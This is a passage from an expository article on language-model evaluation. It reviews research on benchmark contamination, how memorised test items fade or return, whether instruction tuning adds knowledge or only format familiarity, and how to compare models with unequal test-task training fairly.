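The experiment was also less realistic than the rate of 4 in 10,000 suggests. Duplicates made up 5% of the training set, and over ten passes the model saw versions of each mystery 40 times. In real data, one text can duplicate several test items. If each text matched only one of MBPP's 257 test exercises, then at the same rate a tenth of the corpus would have to be MBPP duplicates. The experiment gave every mystery its own four duplicates, so the total share of benchmark material was probably higher than in an ordinary corpus. The duplicates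 were also added during fine-tuning, so the model had no later training in which to forget them.

### Copies of a mathematics test in pretraining

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained language models from scratch on web text mixed with exact copies of the MATH test, which contains 5,000 competition problems with full solutions. The models had 34 million to 344 million parameters, and the number of copies ranged from zero to 3,162. The models had to be this small because each combination of model size and number of copies needed its own training run.

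With up to ten copies of the test problems in their training data, the models solved hardly more problems than otherwise identical models trained without them. At around 100 copies, which made up about 2% of the largest model's training text, accuracy jumped close to the maximum. This gain was entirely memorisation, since accuracy fell to between zero and 0.04% when the researchers reworded the problems or changed their numbers, however many copies of the originals the model had trained on.

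A single copy did affect the models' loss on the correct solutions, meaning how badly they predicted the text. For the clean models, the researchers fitted a curve of the form

$$L(C) = E + kC^{-\alpha},$$

where $C$ is the computing power used in training and $k$ and $\alpha$ are constants. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power, and its estimated value was 3.594. Nearly all the models trained with one copy had a lower loss than this. Taken literally, one copy of the test was worth more than infinite computing power. But the fit comes from five small model sizes, and it implies that no amount of clean web text could teach a model to predict mathematical solutions any better, which is hard to believe. The finding that a single copy leaves a detectable trace doesn't depend on this extrapolation. The trace just isn't large enough to help a small model write a correct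 solution.

To solve a problem from memory, the model must reproduce a solution that may be hundreds of *tokens* long (words or pieces of words). If it gets each token right with a probability of 0.99, it completes a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. In general, the chance of reproducing $T$ tokens is

$$P(T) = \exp\left(-\sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t\right), \qquad L_t \approx e + At^{-\gamma},$$

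where $L_t$ is the loss on token $t$ and $e$, $A$ and $\gamma$ are fitted constants. The loss usually falls as the solution goes on, because the earlier tokens remind the model of what comes next. If $e$ is above zero, the chance of success still shrinks exponentially with length. If $e$ is close to zero and $\gamma$ is greater than 1, the sum levels off, and the model can recite solutions of any length.

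This makes memorised answers sensitive to *temperature*, which controls how often a model picks a next token other than the most probable one. At a temperature of zero, it never does. Raising the temperature from zero to 1 roughly halved accuracy for models trained on ten copies or fewer. For models trained on 1,000 copies, it cut accuracy by a factor of up to 40, to the level of the clean models.

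Schaeffer and colleagues call high temperature a "truth serum" for this reason. It may be a useful warning sign, but these models had almost no real mathematical ability. The experiment therefore can't show how well the method separates memory from skill in a model that has both. The method would also be less useful for tests with short answers, which give a model fewer chances to go wrong.

### Dose, model size and the form of the answer

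Multiple-choice tests are much easier to inflate. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained language models from scratch and inserted questions from seven benchmarks, with their answers, at random points in the training text. Some questions appeared four times, some 12 and some 144, and 10,000 never appeared. They removed near-duplicate questions so that training on one wouldn't give away another. They trained every model on about 20 tokens per parameter, known as "Chinchilla-optimal" after the model whose developers recommended that amount.

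| Parameters | Questions not in training | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Four copies raised the 350-million-parameter model's accuracy by 11 points. On MATH, a model of nearly the same size, trained on the same number of tokens per parameter, gained almost nothing from ten copies. The form of the answer is a likely reason, although the tests differ in other ways. Weak memorisation may be enough when the model only has to rank a few options by probability.

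Larger models also memorise more from the same number of copies. When Bordt and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the same 7 billion tokens, four copies of the overlapping data added 5 points to the smallest model's score and 20 to the largest's. A number of copies that is harmless in a small model may therefore not be harmless in a large one.

Training on more data reduces the advantage from overlap. Twelve copies gave the smallest model an 18-point advantage when it trained on twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, but no detectable advantage at 15 times that amount. Developers now routinely train on much more than the Chinchilla-optimal amount. Meta, for example, trained Llama 3 70B on more than ten times as much.

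### How contamination fades

The main reason for this is forgetting. In another experiment, Bordt and colleagues inserted all the test questions early in training and then continued with clean text. After further training on five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, the smallest model did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on new ones. When the model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens instead of new clean text, it kept part of its advantage on the questions it had seen.

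Forgetting may not be complete, however. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with the same benchmark questions and also found that the effect faded. But after the same amount of further training, the effect was still statistically significant for questions repeated 144 times and for those repeated the fewest times. It was not significant for those in between. The paper attributes this uneven pattern to differences between the groups of questions.

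Bordt and colleagues also took a larger model, a partly trained version of the earlier Olmo model OLMo-7B, and trained it on four copies of each of four benchmarks. Its accuracy rose by an average of 17 points. They then resumed training on the model's normal data, and after 13% of the remaining training, 87% of the gain had disappeared. On two of the benchmarks, an advantage of about two points remained.

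They could not run such experiments on the largest models, so they estimated forgetting from *weight decay*, a standard technique that shrinks all of a model's weights slightly at each training step. The fraction of an update made at step $t_1$ that is left at step $t_2$ is

$$w = \prod_{i=t_1+1}^{t_2}(1-\eta_i\lambda),$$

where $\eta_i$ is the learning rate at step $i$ and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, for example, 5% is left after 100,000 steps. In their small models, forgetting was faster than this formula predicts. On that basis, they estimate that Llama 3 405B had probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data by the end, and OLMo-7B the first 40%.

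The estimate is rough, because early data also affects how a model learns from later data, and this effect can outlast the original update. It is also little reassurance when test items are scattered through the whole corpus, as web copies usually are, because Bordt and colleagues found that questions spread evenly through training had a stronger effect than those concentrated near the beginning or even the end. The instruction data that developers mix into midtraining comes late, so the model has little training left in which to forget it.

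Fine-tuning can also bring back an effect that seemed to have disappeared. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026), researchers added five copies of test sets early in a further round of pretraining for Qwen2.5 models. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, jumped and then fell back to the level of a matching model trained without the test sets. After fine-tuning, the gap could reappear, reaching 4% for the smallest model. Fine-tuning on example answers generally exposed the contamination more than reinforcement learning did. A base model that looks clean may therefore still give its fine-tuned version an unfair advantage.

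Schaeffer and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on MATH's separate training problems. This lowered the loss on test solutions for models that had trained on fewer than ten copies of the test, but raised it for models that had trained on more. On altered problems that none of the models had seen, the loss fell in 14 of 17 cases. The heavily contaminated models were getting better at mathematics in general but forgetting the test solutions, and the forgetting had the larger effect on the original test. Comparing scores on a contaminated test before and after fine-tuning can therefore make an improvement in ability look like a decline.

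### Test questions without their answers

*Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data* (Dubey, 2024) examined what happens when a model trains on the test's texts but not on their correct labels. Some competitions allow and even encourage this.

For each of 25 text-classification tasks, Dubey gave two older language models, BERT and GPT-2, extra pretraining on 50 to 500 unlabelled texts, using either the test texts or different texts from the same dataset. Dubey then trained the models on 50 or 100 labelled examples and tested them. The extra pretraining raised average accuracy by between 2 and 6 points, depending on the setup. Using the test texts rather than different texts changed average accuracy by less than half a point in either direction.

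The result was the same when Mistral 7B, a newer model, trained on unlabelled prompts and then answered zero-shot, without labelled examples. Dubey also ran the order-based contamination test of Oren and colleagues on one task. It flagged the model that had trained on test texts, even though that model's score was not inflated. A positive result from such a test therefore doesn't by itself show that a score is too high.

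This evidence is strong because Dubey repeated the comparisons with many random samples, and warns that a single sample per task would have suggested a bias about half the time. But the experiment covers only classification and short periods of extra training, not the original pretraining. Dubey also points out that the general benefit of training on a benchmark's kind of text could itself be unfair. A model trained on such text may beat one that wasn't, without being any better at real tasks.

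### Other items from the same dataset

Palavalli and colleagues made a similar comparison with the answers included. They found that adding other items from a dataset often helps about as much as adding the test items, though this was much more true for some tasks than for others. The table shows the share of exact answers on two reading tests after the final round of fine-tuning, which every model received.

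| Extra pretraining | SQuAD (questions about a passage) | Children's Book Test (missing words in stories) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 19.4% |
| Other items from the dataset | 52.4% | 44.2% |
| The test items | 53.4% | 52.1% |

On SQuAD, nearly all of the 12-point gain came from training on the same kind of material as the test. On the Children's Book Test, such training accounted for about 25 points of the 33-point gain, and training on the test items added the other eight. On three summarisation tasks, the two kinds of data had nearly equal effects. The models saw the extra data near the end of training, so the effects might have been smaller if it had come earlier.

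The form of the leaked data mattered too. When the extra pretraining used SQuAD's test questions and answers without the passages, the final score was 38.8%, lower than with no extra pretraining. Palavalli and colleagues suggest that the score may have dropped because the leaked data was in a different format from the test.

### Pretraining data chosen to suit a benchmark

Developers can deliberately get much of the benefit of domain overlap without using any test items. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that compares the embeddings of benchmark examples with those of 10 million web documents, ranks the documents by similarity and trains a simple classifier to find more like the highest-ranked ones. The researchers kept the top 10% of a web corpus and trained models on it. They chose the documents using only the benchmarks' training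 examples.

They trained more than 500 models to compare this method with others. When the targets were ten standard benchmarks, including MMLU and TriviaQA, existing ways of filtering web data needed 1.8 to 2.8 times as much computation as this method to reach the same average score. Training on unfiltered data needed 4.7 times as much.

Leaked test items do not explain the gain. Using the test sets instead of the training sets to choose documents barely changed the average score (62.4% versus 62.3%). Removing documents that shared word sequences with the tests lowered the average by only 0.2 points. That filter could miss paraphrases, but even the highest-ranked documents had a similarity of only about 0.5 to the benchmark examples. Kim and colleagues got a similar result when they selected by vocabulary.

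The improvement was partly specific to the target benchmarks. The researchers also tested larger models, with 7 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, on 39 other benchmarks.

| How the pretraining documents were chosen | Ten standard benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| To match the ten standard benchmarks | 66.5% | 44.2% |
| To match the 39 other benchmarks | 65.0% | 46.4% |
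| With an existing general-purpose filter | 64.8% | 46.3% |

Of the three models, the one built for the ten standard benchmarks came first on those and last on the others. Someone who looked only at the standard scores would have picked the wrong model for general use. Selecting data for a single benchmark had much stronger side effects. In a smaller experiment, a model whose data matched MMLU scored 53.0% on that test. A model whose data matched HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, scored 28.7% on MMLU, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

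Matching a wide range of tasks did not have this drawback. The model built for the 39 other benchmarks also did slightly better than the model trained with the general-purpose filter on the ten benchmarks it had not targeted. In smaller experiments, scores on those ten generally improved as the researchers added targets beyond the first five. Domain overlap can therefore produce either a narrow advantage or broadly useful skills, depending on how varied the chosen data is.

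## Does instruction tuning add knowledge, or only familiarity with the task format?

Fine-tuning on questions and answers may give a model new facts and skills, or it may only train the model to present what it already has in the format a test requires. Either would raise a zero-shot score. If the second explanation is right, an instruction-tuned model's success on a new task is mainly evidence about its pretraining data.

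### The superficial alignment hypothesis

"Alignment" here means turning a base model into a helpful assistant. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*: a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on only 1,000 pairs of requests and responses, three-quarters of them from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. Human judges rated the resulting model's responses at least as good as those of GPT-4, then the leading model, in 43% of cases. The judges also tended to prefer its responses to those of a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples.

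This shows that a small dataset is enough to make a good assistant, but a large one might still add knowledge. People who compare two chatbot responses may also care more about tone and layout than about accuracy.

The hypothesis that instruction tuning adds only familiarity with the task format would be weakened if scores on tests with right answers kept rising long after the model had learned the format, or if the model could use facts that appeared only in its fine-tuning data. It gains support when a method that supplies the format, with little or no relevant content, produces most of the improvement.

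### Supplying the format without the content

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) showed base models the format in the prompt instead of changing their weights. Their method, URIAL, begins every prompt with about 1,000 tokens containing a description of a helpful assistant and the same three sample exchanges. OpenAI models rated the responses from 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety. The base model Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with URIAL, compared with 4.44 for its official instruction-tuned version. Llama-2-70B averaged 4.74 with URIAL, compared with 4.67 for Meta's chat version and 3.33 for the base model with a bare template. The smaller Llama-2-7B scored slightly lower with URIAL than its chat version did.

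Lin and colleagues also checked, for each token in the chat version's answers, what the base model would have written next. The base model's first choice was the same token 77.7% of the time. Many of the clearest differences involved words like "However", "Thank" and "sorry".

That percentage is weaker evidence than it looks, because at each step the base model was given the chat version's answer so far, and the first few words of an answer can determine much of the rest. Lin and colleagues also accept that coding and mathematics may still need fine-tuning.

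Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned models on the LIMA responses with the requests deleted. A model might train on a travel itinerary, for example, without seeing the request for it. In other runs they kept the requests but trained on only one narrow task. A language model then compared each resulting model's answers with those of the same base model after ordinary instruction tuning on LIMA. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the models trained without requests or on one task, where 50% would mean equal quality.

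| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Responses without requests | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School maths problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Training on responses alone can't teach a model which response goes with which request, so the base models must already have had some grasp of that. In 80.4% of cases, Llama-2-7B assigned a higher probability to a request's real response than to a response to some other request before any tuning, and instruction tuning did not improve this rate. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) ran a version of the responses-only experiment and also found that the models could process instructions.

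The results for narrow tasks are more surprising, because training on poems made the models better at answering other requests. The exception was chess, where the models answered almost everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues also got a win rate of 24.4% from Llama-2-7B without fine-tuning it, by adjusting its word probabilities with three handwritten rules. The rules made the model more likely to stop as the response grew longer, discouraged repetition and changed the probabilities of 15 words.

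One possible objection is that the base models were already trained on instruction data during pretraining. Llama 2's pretraining data is not public, but OLMo's developers did not deliberately include instruction data, and its results were similar. The skill probably comes from ordinary web text, which contains many questions followed by answers. A larger limitation is that a win rate measures whether a response looks suitable, so it is good evidence that following instructions requires little new learning but much weaker evidence about whether the answers are correct.

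### Instructions with the meaning removed

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, tuned a 770-million-parameter model on 756 tasks with reference answers and tested it on 119 others. Each prompt normally contained a definition of the task and one or two examples. In one experiment, they reduced each definition to a list of permitted labels, or removed it if the task had no labels. In another, they trained the model with examples whose answers had the right form but were wrong.

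Models trained on the stripped definitions did almost as well as models trained on the originals. Wrong examples also did little harm when each task had at most 50 training items. Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023) similarly found in *Did You Read the Instructions?* that scores fell substantially only when they removed the parts of a definition that describe the output, especially the labels.

But in Kung and Peng's experiments, a model with a stripped definition still had correct examples, and a model with wrong examples still had the definition. The results therefore show that neither the full definition nor correct examples are essential when the other is present.

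Their comparison with guessing is more informative. Before tuning, only 27% of the model's answers on classification tasks were permitted labels, and 12.8% were correct. Training on a single item per task raised these figures to 97% and 43%. Picking a permitted label at random would score 42.6%, so nearly all of the early gain could have come from learning to give a valid answer. With 200 items per task, accuracy reached 52%, which guessing can't explain.

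Kung and Peng then forced each model to choose one of the permitted labels. The version of TK-Instruct in this table was trained on ten items per task.

| Model | Answers that were permitted labels | Accuracy | Accuracy when forced to choose a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 100% | 42.7% | – |
| T0 | 64.6% | 34.0% | 51.3% |
| TK-Instruct | 96.2% | 44.3% | 47.1% |

T0 went from worse than guessing to the best of the three. The original ranking had mostly measured familiarity with the format.

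These models were small and are now old. The researchers also tested Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on a wide range of requests. Removing the task definitions at test time lowered its score by 3.4 points on classification tasks but by 9.6 on tasks that required it to write text, so it evidently did use the instructions when the labels alone could not identify the task.

### How little information a current model needs

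Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace vague terms like "knowledge" and "format" with a quantity of information. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\operatorname{len}(P) : \operatorname{score}(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

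This is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target score when it has access to the model. The length includes any prompt, training examples or extra weights the program uses, but not the model itself. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that very short programs are enough for many hard tasks when they have access to a pretrained model. Nobody can compute the true minimum length, so the researchers searched for short programs that work, and the lengths of those programs are upper limits on the minimum.

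With a plain prompt, three recent open base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the school maths problems in GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the score of the largest, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. A program that small can't hold much mathematics, so most of the ability must already have been in the base model.

The results for SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, are harder to fit to the hypothesis. The best score the researchers could get from its pretrained version was 58.4%, and the score levelled off only when the program reached about 6 gigabytes. After the developers' full fine-tuning, the model reached 82.8%, and programs longer than about a kilobyte barely raised the score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues say that fine-tuning makes existing abilities much easier to reach. It seems to have done that here, but it also raised the highest score they could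 find by 24 points.

The developers had included GSM8K's training problems in the fine-tuning, which may explain part of the rise. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the researchers adapted the pretrained model using an expanded version of the same problems.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) used a different definition, counting a change as superficial if one could reproduce it by adjusting only the model's last step, which turns its internal state into word probabilities. By that definition, much of alignment was superficial, especially for safety and avoiding toxic language, but mathematical reasoning needed changes beyond the last step. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that adjusting the last step is an inefficient way to adapt a model, producing neither short programs nor high scores. A skill may need changes elsewhere in the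 network but very little new information.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacked

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested directly whether fine-tuning can add facts. They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, a large set of factual questions, each 170 times across ten different prompts. If the model never gave the right answer, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The questions all had the same simple form, so format could not explain differences in results between the datasets.

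The model learnt the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, though after 50 passes through the data it could reproduce all of them. Its accuracy on other questions fell as it did so. A fitted line summarises the pattern:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u,$$

where $k$ and $u$ are the shares of the fine-tuning set made up of known and unknown facts that the model has learnt. With a half-and-half dataset, a model that has learnt only the known facts should score about 40.6%. Once it has learnt the unknown ones as well, it should score about 36.4%.

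After 50 training passes through a dataset containing only facts the base model lacked, accuracy was 25.8%, down from 37.5% at the best stopping point. On questions the base model had always answered correctly, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. The researchers think the model learns to give answers that aren't based on its existing knowledge. Replacing the unknown answers in the training data with "I don't know" largely prevented the decline.

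Fine-tuning can therefore add facts, but in this experiment it did so slowly and made the model worse on other questions. The test questions did not cover the new facts, so the experiment could measure only the harm from learning them. It also used only one model. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) points out that such studies have mostly mixed different types of knowledge in training, and it separates them.

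Gekhman and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on facts the base model got right only some of the time gave an overall accuracy of 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for fine-tuning on facts it always got right. Most of the benefit was on other facts the model had previously recalled unreliably. The tuning evidently improved the model's access to facts it already had, an effect that is neither new knowledge nor familiarity with the task format.

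### Scores that keep rising

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned base models on increasing amounts of data for mathematics, programming, instruction following and questions that take several steps. Accuracy $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as

$$P \propto D^{1/b},$$

where $b$ is a constant for each model and task. If $b$ were 4, for example, doubling the score would take 16 times as many examples. The curve for mathematics had a similar shape on GSM1k, a privately held set of new problems, so leaked test items are an unlikely explanation.

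For mathematics and multi-step questions, the researchers had GPT-4o classify the mistakes. Most of the improvement in format came within the first 100 examples, while mistakes in reasoning and arithmetic kept declining, which counts against the hypothesis. However, the classification does not fully separate the two kinds of mistake, because one answer could contain both. The total number of mistakes in mathematics also correlated closely with both reasoning mistakes ($r^2$ of 0.98) and format mistakes ($r^2$ of 0.93).

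The researchers also tuned one model on 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 GSM8K training problems. The LIMA model solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems and the GSM8K model solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA model's responses in 84.4% of cases and the GSM8K model's in 0.24%. Preference ratings like those behind the original hypothesis can evidently fail to reflect a large difference in correctness.

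GSM8K's training problems come from the same source as its test problems and have answers in the same format, though, so the 32-point gap combines domain overlap, task familiarity and whatever else the model learnt, and doesn't measure new reasoning ability. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also object that continued improvement refutes only a version of the hypothesis in which a few examples bring a model to its best possible score. A model may need only a little information to reach 70% accuracy but much more to reach 95%.

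### Picking a letter or scoring each answer

Even with no fine-tuning, the form of the answer can change a score dramatically. There are two common ways to run a multiple-choice test on a language model. For the question about the price of twelve pencils, the software can show the options and see whether the model gives "B" the highest probability. Or it can show only the question and compare the probabilities of "£1.35", "£1.80" and the other answers. The second method usually needs a correction for length, such as

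$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{\ln P(a \mid q)}{\text{number of characters in } a},$$

where $q$ is the question and $a$ a possible answer. Without it, short answers have an advantage.

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for multiple-choice tests, reports that Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% on ARC-Challenge when it picked a letter and 69.0% when the software scored each answer instead. The eight weakest of the 15 models did little better than chance with letters but clearly better by the other method. An OLMo model with 7 billion parameters stayed at chance on the lettered version of MMLU until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, while its score by the other method was already rising. The lettered test alone would have suggested a sudden gain in knowledge, when the model had really learnt to use the letters.

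*Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison zero-shot on 22 models, including the Qwen3 family. The table gives average accuracy.

| Benchmark | Picking a letter | Scoring each answer |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 77.8% | 41.5% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a description) | 34.4% | 70.8% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 60.3% | 78.0% |

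Ten examples in the prompt narrowed these gaps but often did not close them. Lack of practice at answering with letters can't fully explain the gaps, because the problem itself also differs somewhat between the two methods. A question like "Which of the following is renewable?" makes little sense without its options, whereas the task in HellaSwag is to identify how a passage continues, which is close to what a base model does in pretraining.

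OLMES runs both versions and reports the better score, as does *2 OLMo 2 Furious*. This is fairer to weak base models than using the letter version alone, but models that have practised the format still have an advantage. If Llama 3 70B had never learnt to answer with letters, its reported ARC-Challenge score would have been at most about 69%, even with the same knowledge of science.

### A two-by-two design

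To separate the effects of format and content, researchers can train four copies of the same base model on data that varies each independently. Suppose the test consists of multiple-choice questions about tax law. Each copy's training data has two parts of equal length. The scores below are invented.

| Condition | First part | Second part | Invented score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Articles about capital cities | Gardening guides | 31% |
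| Format only | Multiple-choice quizzes about capital cities | Gardening guides | 55% |
| Content only | Articles about capital cities | Tax guides | 34% |
| Both | Multiple-choice quizzes about capital cities | Tax guides | 70% |

The articles cover the same facts as the quizzes, so the two differ only in format. The gardening guides control for the general effect of training on guides. The quizzes must not mention tax, and the tax guides must not contain questions with answers.

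The format effect is 24 points without the tax guides (55 − 31) and 36 points with them (70 − 34). The knowledge effect is 3 points without the quizzes (34 − 31) and 15 points with them (70 − 55). The interaction is the difference between the two knowledge effects:

$$(S_{\text{both}} - S_{\text{format}}) - (S_{\text{content}} - S_{\text{neither}}) = 15 - 3 = 12.$$

A company that compared only the first and last rows might credit its tax guides with a 39-point gain. If it skipped the quizzes, it might conclude the guides were useless.

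The interaction need not mean that practice with quizzes helped the model learn tax law. Suppose the model knows a share $k$ of the answers and manages to express its knowledge as a letter on a share $v$ of the questions. Otherwise it guesses among four options. Its score is then

$$s = \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{3}{4}vk.$$

The invented scores follow from $v = 0.2$ without quizzes and $v = 1$ with them, and from $k = 0.4$ without tax guides and $k = 0.6$ with them. The model learned the same amount from the guides with or without the quizzes, but most of that gain appears in the score only when the model can use the letters.

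The "no content" rows start at $k = 0.4$ because pretraining supplied some tax law. To measure the effect of having the content at all, the test would need rules passed after the pretraining data was collected. Invented rules would also work in principle, but Gekhman and colleagues avoided fake facts because models might treat them differently from real ones.

Raghavendra and colleagues ran an experiment close to this design. They wrote questions about 100 news events that happened after Llama 3 8B's stated training-data cutoff. Some questions were about the event itself, and others required a further step, such as naming a singer's father. They trained the model on the events, on multi-step questions about older facts, on both, or on neither.

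| Training | Direct questions | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8% | 12% |
| Practice with multi-step questions | 32% | 27% |
| News events | 65% | 37% |
| Both | 81% | 55% |

On the two-step questions, training on the events raised accuracy by 25 points without practice and 28 with it. That 3-point interaction is far too small to distinguish from zero with 100 questions. When the researchers put the event in the prompt instead, accuracy was 34% without practice and 71% with it. The interaction there was 22 points, which is probably real. Practice apparently made the model much better at using information in the prompt.

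The cells do not separate knowledge from other effects as well as those in the tax example. The training data on events used the same response format as the practice data, so the "news events" row includes some format practice. The events data also contained the direct questions, so the scores of 65% and 81% largely reflect memorisation. The two-step questions are a better measure of usable knowledge.

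### When the procedure is the knowledge

The design assumes that a model can practise the format of a test without learning what the test measures. That is reasonable if the model practises on quizzes about capital cities and is then tested on tax law, but much less reasonable for mathematics. Raghavendra and colleagues used GSM8K answers that split each problem into smaller questions, each answered in turn. This is a method for solving the problem, even if it could also be called a format.

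Even a convention of style can affect both the format of a model's answers and their quality. Zhou and colleagues began many of the training responses they wrote themselves by acknowledging the question. Early experiments suggested that this improved the model's performance, and the researchers suspected that it helped the model reason in steps.

Long division, translation and programming raise the same difficulty. A "content only" condition for long division would have to describe the method without any worked examples, and a "format only" condition would need worked examples that don't teach division. For skills like these, it makes more sense to measure the effect of practice as a whole and then test how well it transfers, for instance to longer numbers or to problems that need division without mentioning it.

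## How can models with unequal preparation be compared fairly?

A model trained on a test's format can outscore another with just as much knowledge. Developers vary widely in how much of this training they do, and usually don't disclose it, so a leaderboard may partly reflect how well each model was prepared for the tests. Outsiders can't undo this training in a finished model, but they can train every model further on the format until the earlier differences hardly matter.

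### Training on the test task

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) defines *training on the test task* as any use of knowledge about a test's tasks during training. For example, Qwen's developers included instruction data in pretraining, and StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their pretraining data to look more like questions and answers. Google and Meta used such knowledge less directly with Gemma and Llama 3, choosing pretraining mixtures based on their effect on benchmark scores.

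Training on the test task differs from contamination because it can happen without the training data containing any test item or a duplicate of one. It includes task familiarity and some domain overlap, such as training on school maths problems before a test of school maths. Researchers agree that test items should stay out of training data, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard training on the test task as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. It becomes a problem when people compare models that have done different amounts of it, and deleting leaked test items doesn't fix this.

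### Newer and older models at equal compute

The researchers tested 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K. They compared models trained before November 2023 with models trained later, because developers' reports began to mention instruction data in pretraining at around that time. Models also improve with pretraining compute, the number of arithmetic operations that pretraining takes, so the comparison had to allow for it. They fitted this equation:

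$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon.$$

Here $A$ is a model's accuracy, $C$ is its pretraining compute and $r$ is the score expected from guessing. The term with "max" is zero until $\log C$ reaches a threshold $c_e$, and then grows at rate $\alpha$. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. The coefficient $\theta$ is therefore the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute.

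That lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. When they tested the models again, the gap was half a point on each test, which was not statistically significant. The older models had gained much more from the extra training.

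The result held even when the older models had less favourable settings. The researchers chose the best of five learning rates for each newer model and kept standard ones for the older models, and the gap on MMLU was still half a point. The gap also fell among 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, from 6.3 points to 0.1 on MMLU and from 15.4 to 2.7 on GSM8K.

The method worked less well on two harder benchmarks. The gap on MMLU-Pro fell only from 3.6 to 2.4 points, and the gap on the hardest MATH problems fell only from 1.6 to 1.3. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, whereas most of the questions used for fine-tuning had four. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the gap after fine-tuning was 1.6 points and no longer significant, so the tuning data may have been a poor match for the ten-option format.

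The MMLU and GSM8K results also support different conclusions. Wang and Heckel (2026) point out in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* that the fine-tuning questions for MMLU are largely reading comprehension. These questions can't have taught the older models much of the law or medicine in the test, so the newer models' lead probably came from practice with the format. But the 600,000 maths problems used for GSM8K could well have taught the older models some mathematics. The newer models may really have been better at school maths, and the older ones may have caught up by learning it. The GSM8K result is good evidence that newer models didn't get more out of each unit of pretraining compute, but it doesn't show that their higher scores failed to reflect better maths ability.

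### Recreating the lead

To check the explanation, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues produced a similar lead on purpose. Working with older models, they fine-tuned copies of the larger ones on the same task data. At equal compute, the tuned copies led the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models had. When the researchers then fine-tuned both groups, the gap fell to 0.6 points on each test. The method can therefore remove a lead that is known to come from training on task data.

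In a second experiment, the researchers changed the tests instead of the models. Evaluators normally run ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag by scoring each answer. The researchers also ran both tests in the style of MMLU, where the model picks a letter. The table gives the gap between newer and older models in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Scoring each answer | Picking a letter | Picking a letter, after the same fine-tuning |
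|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |

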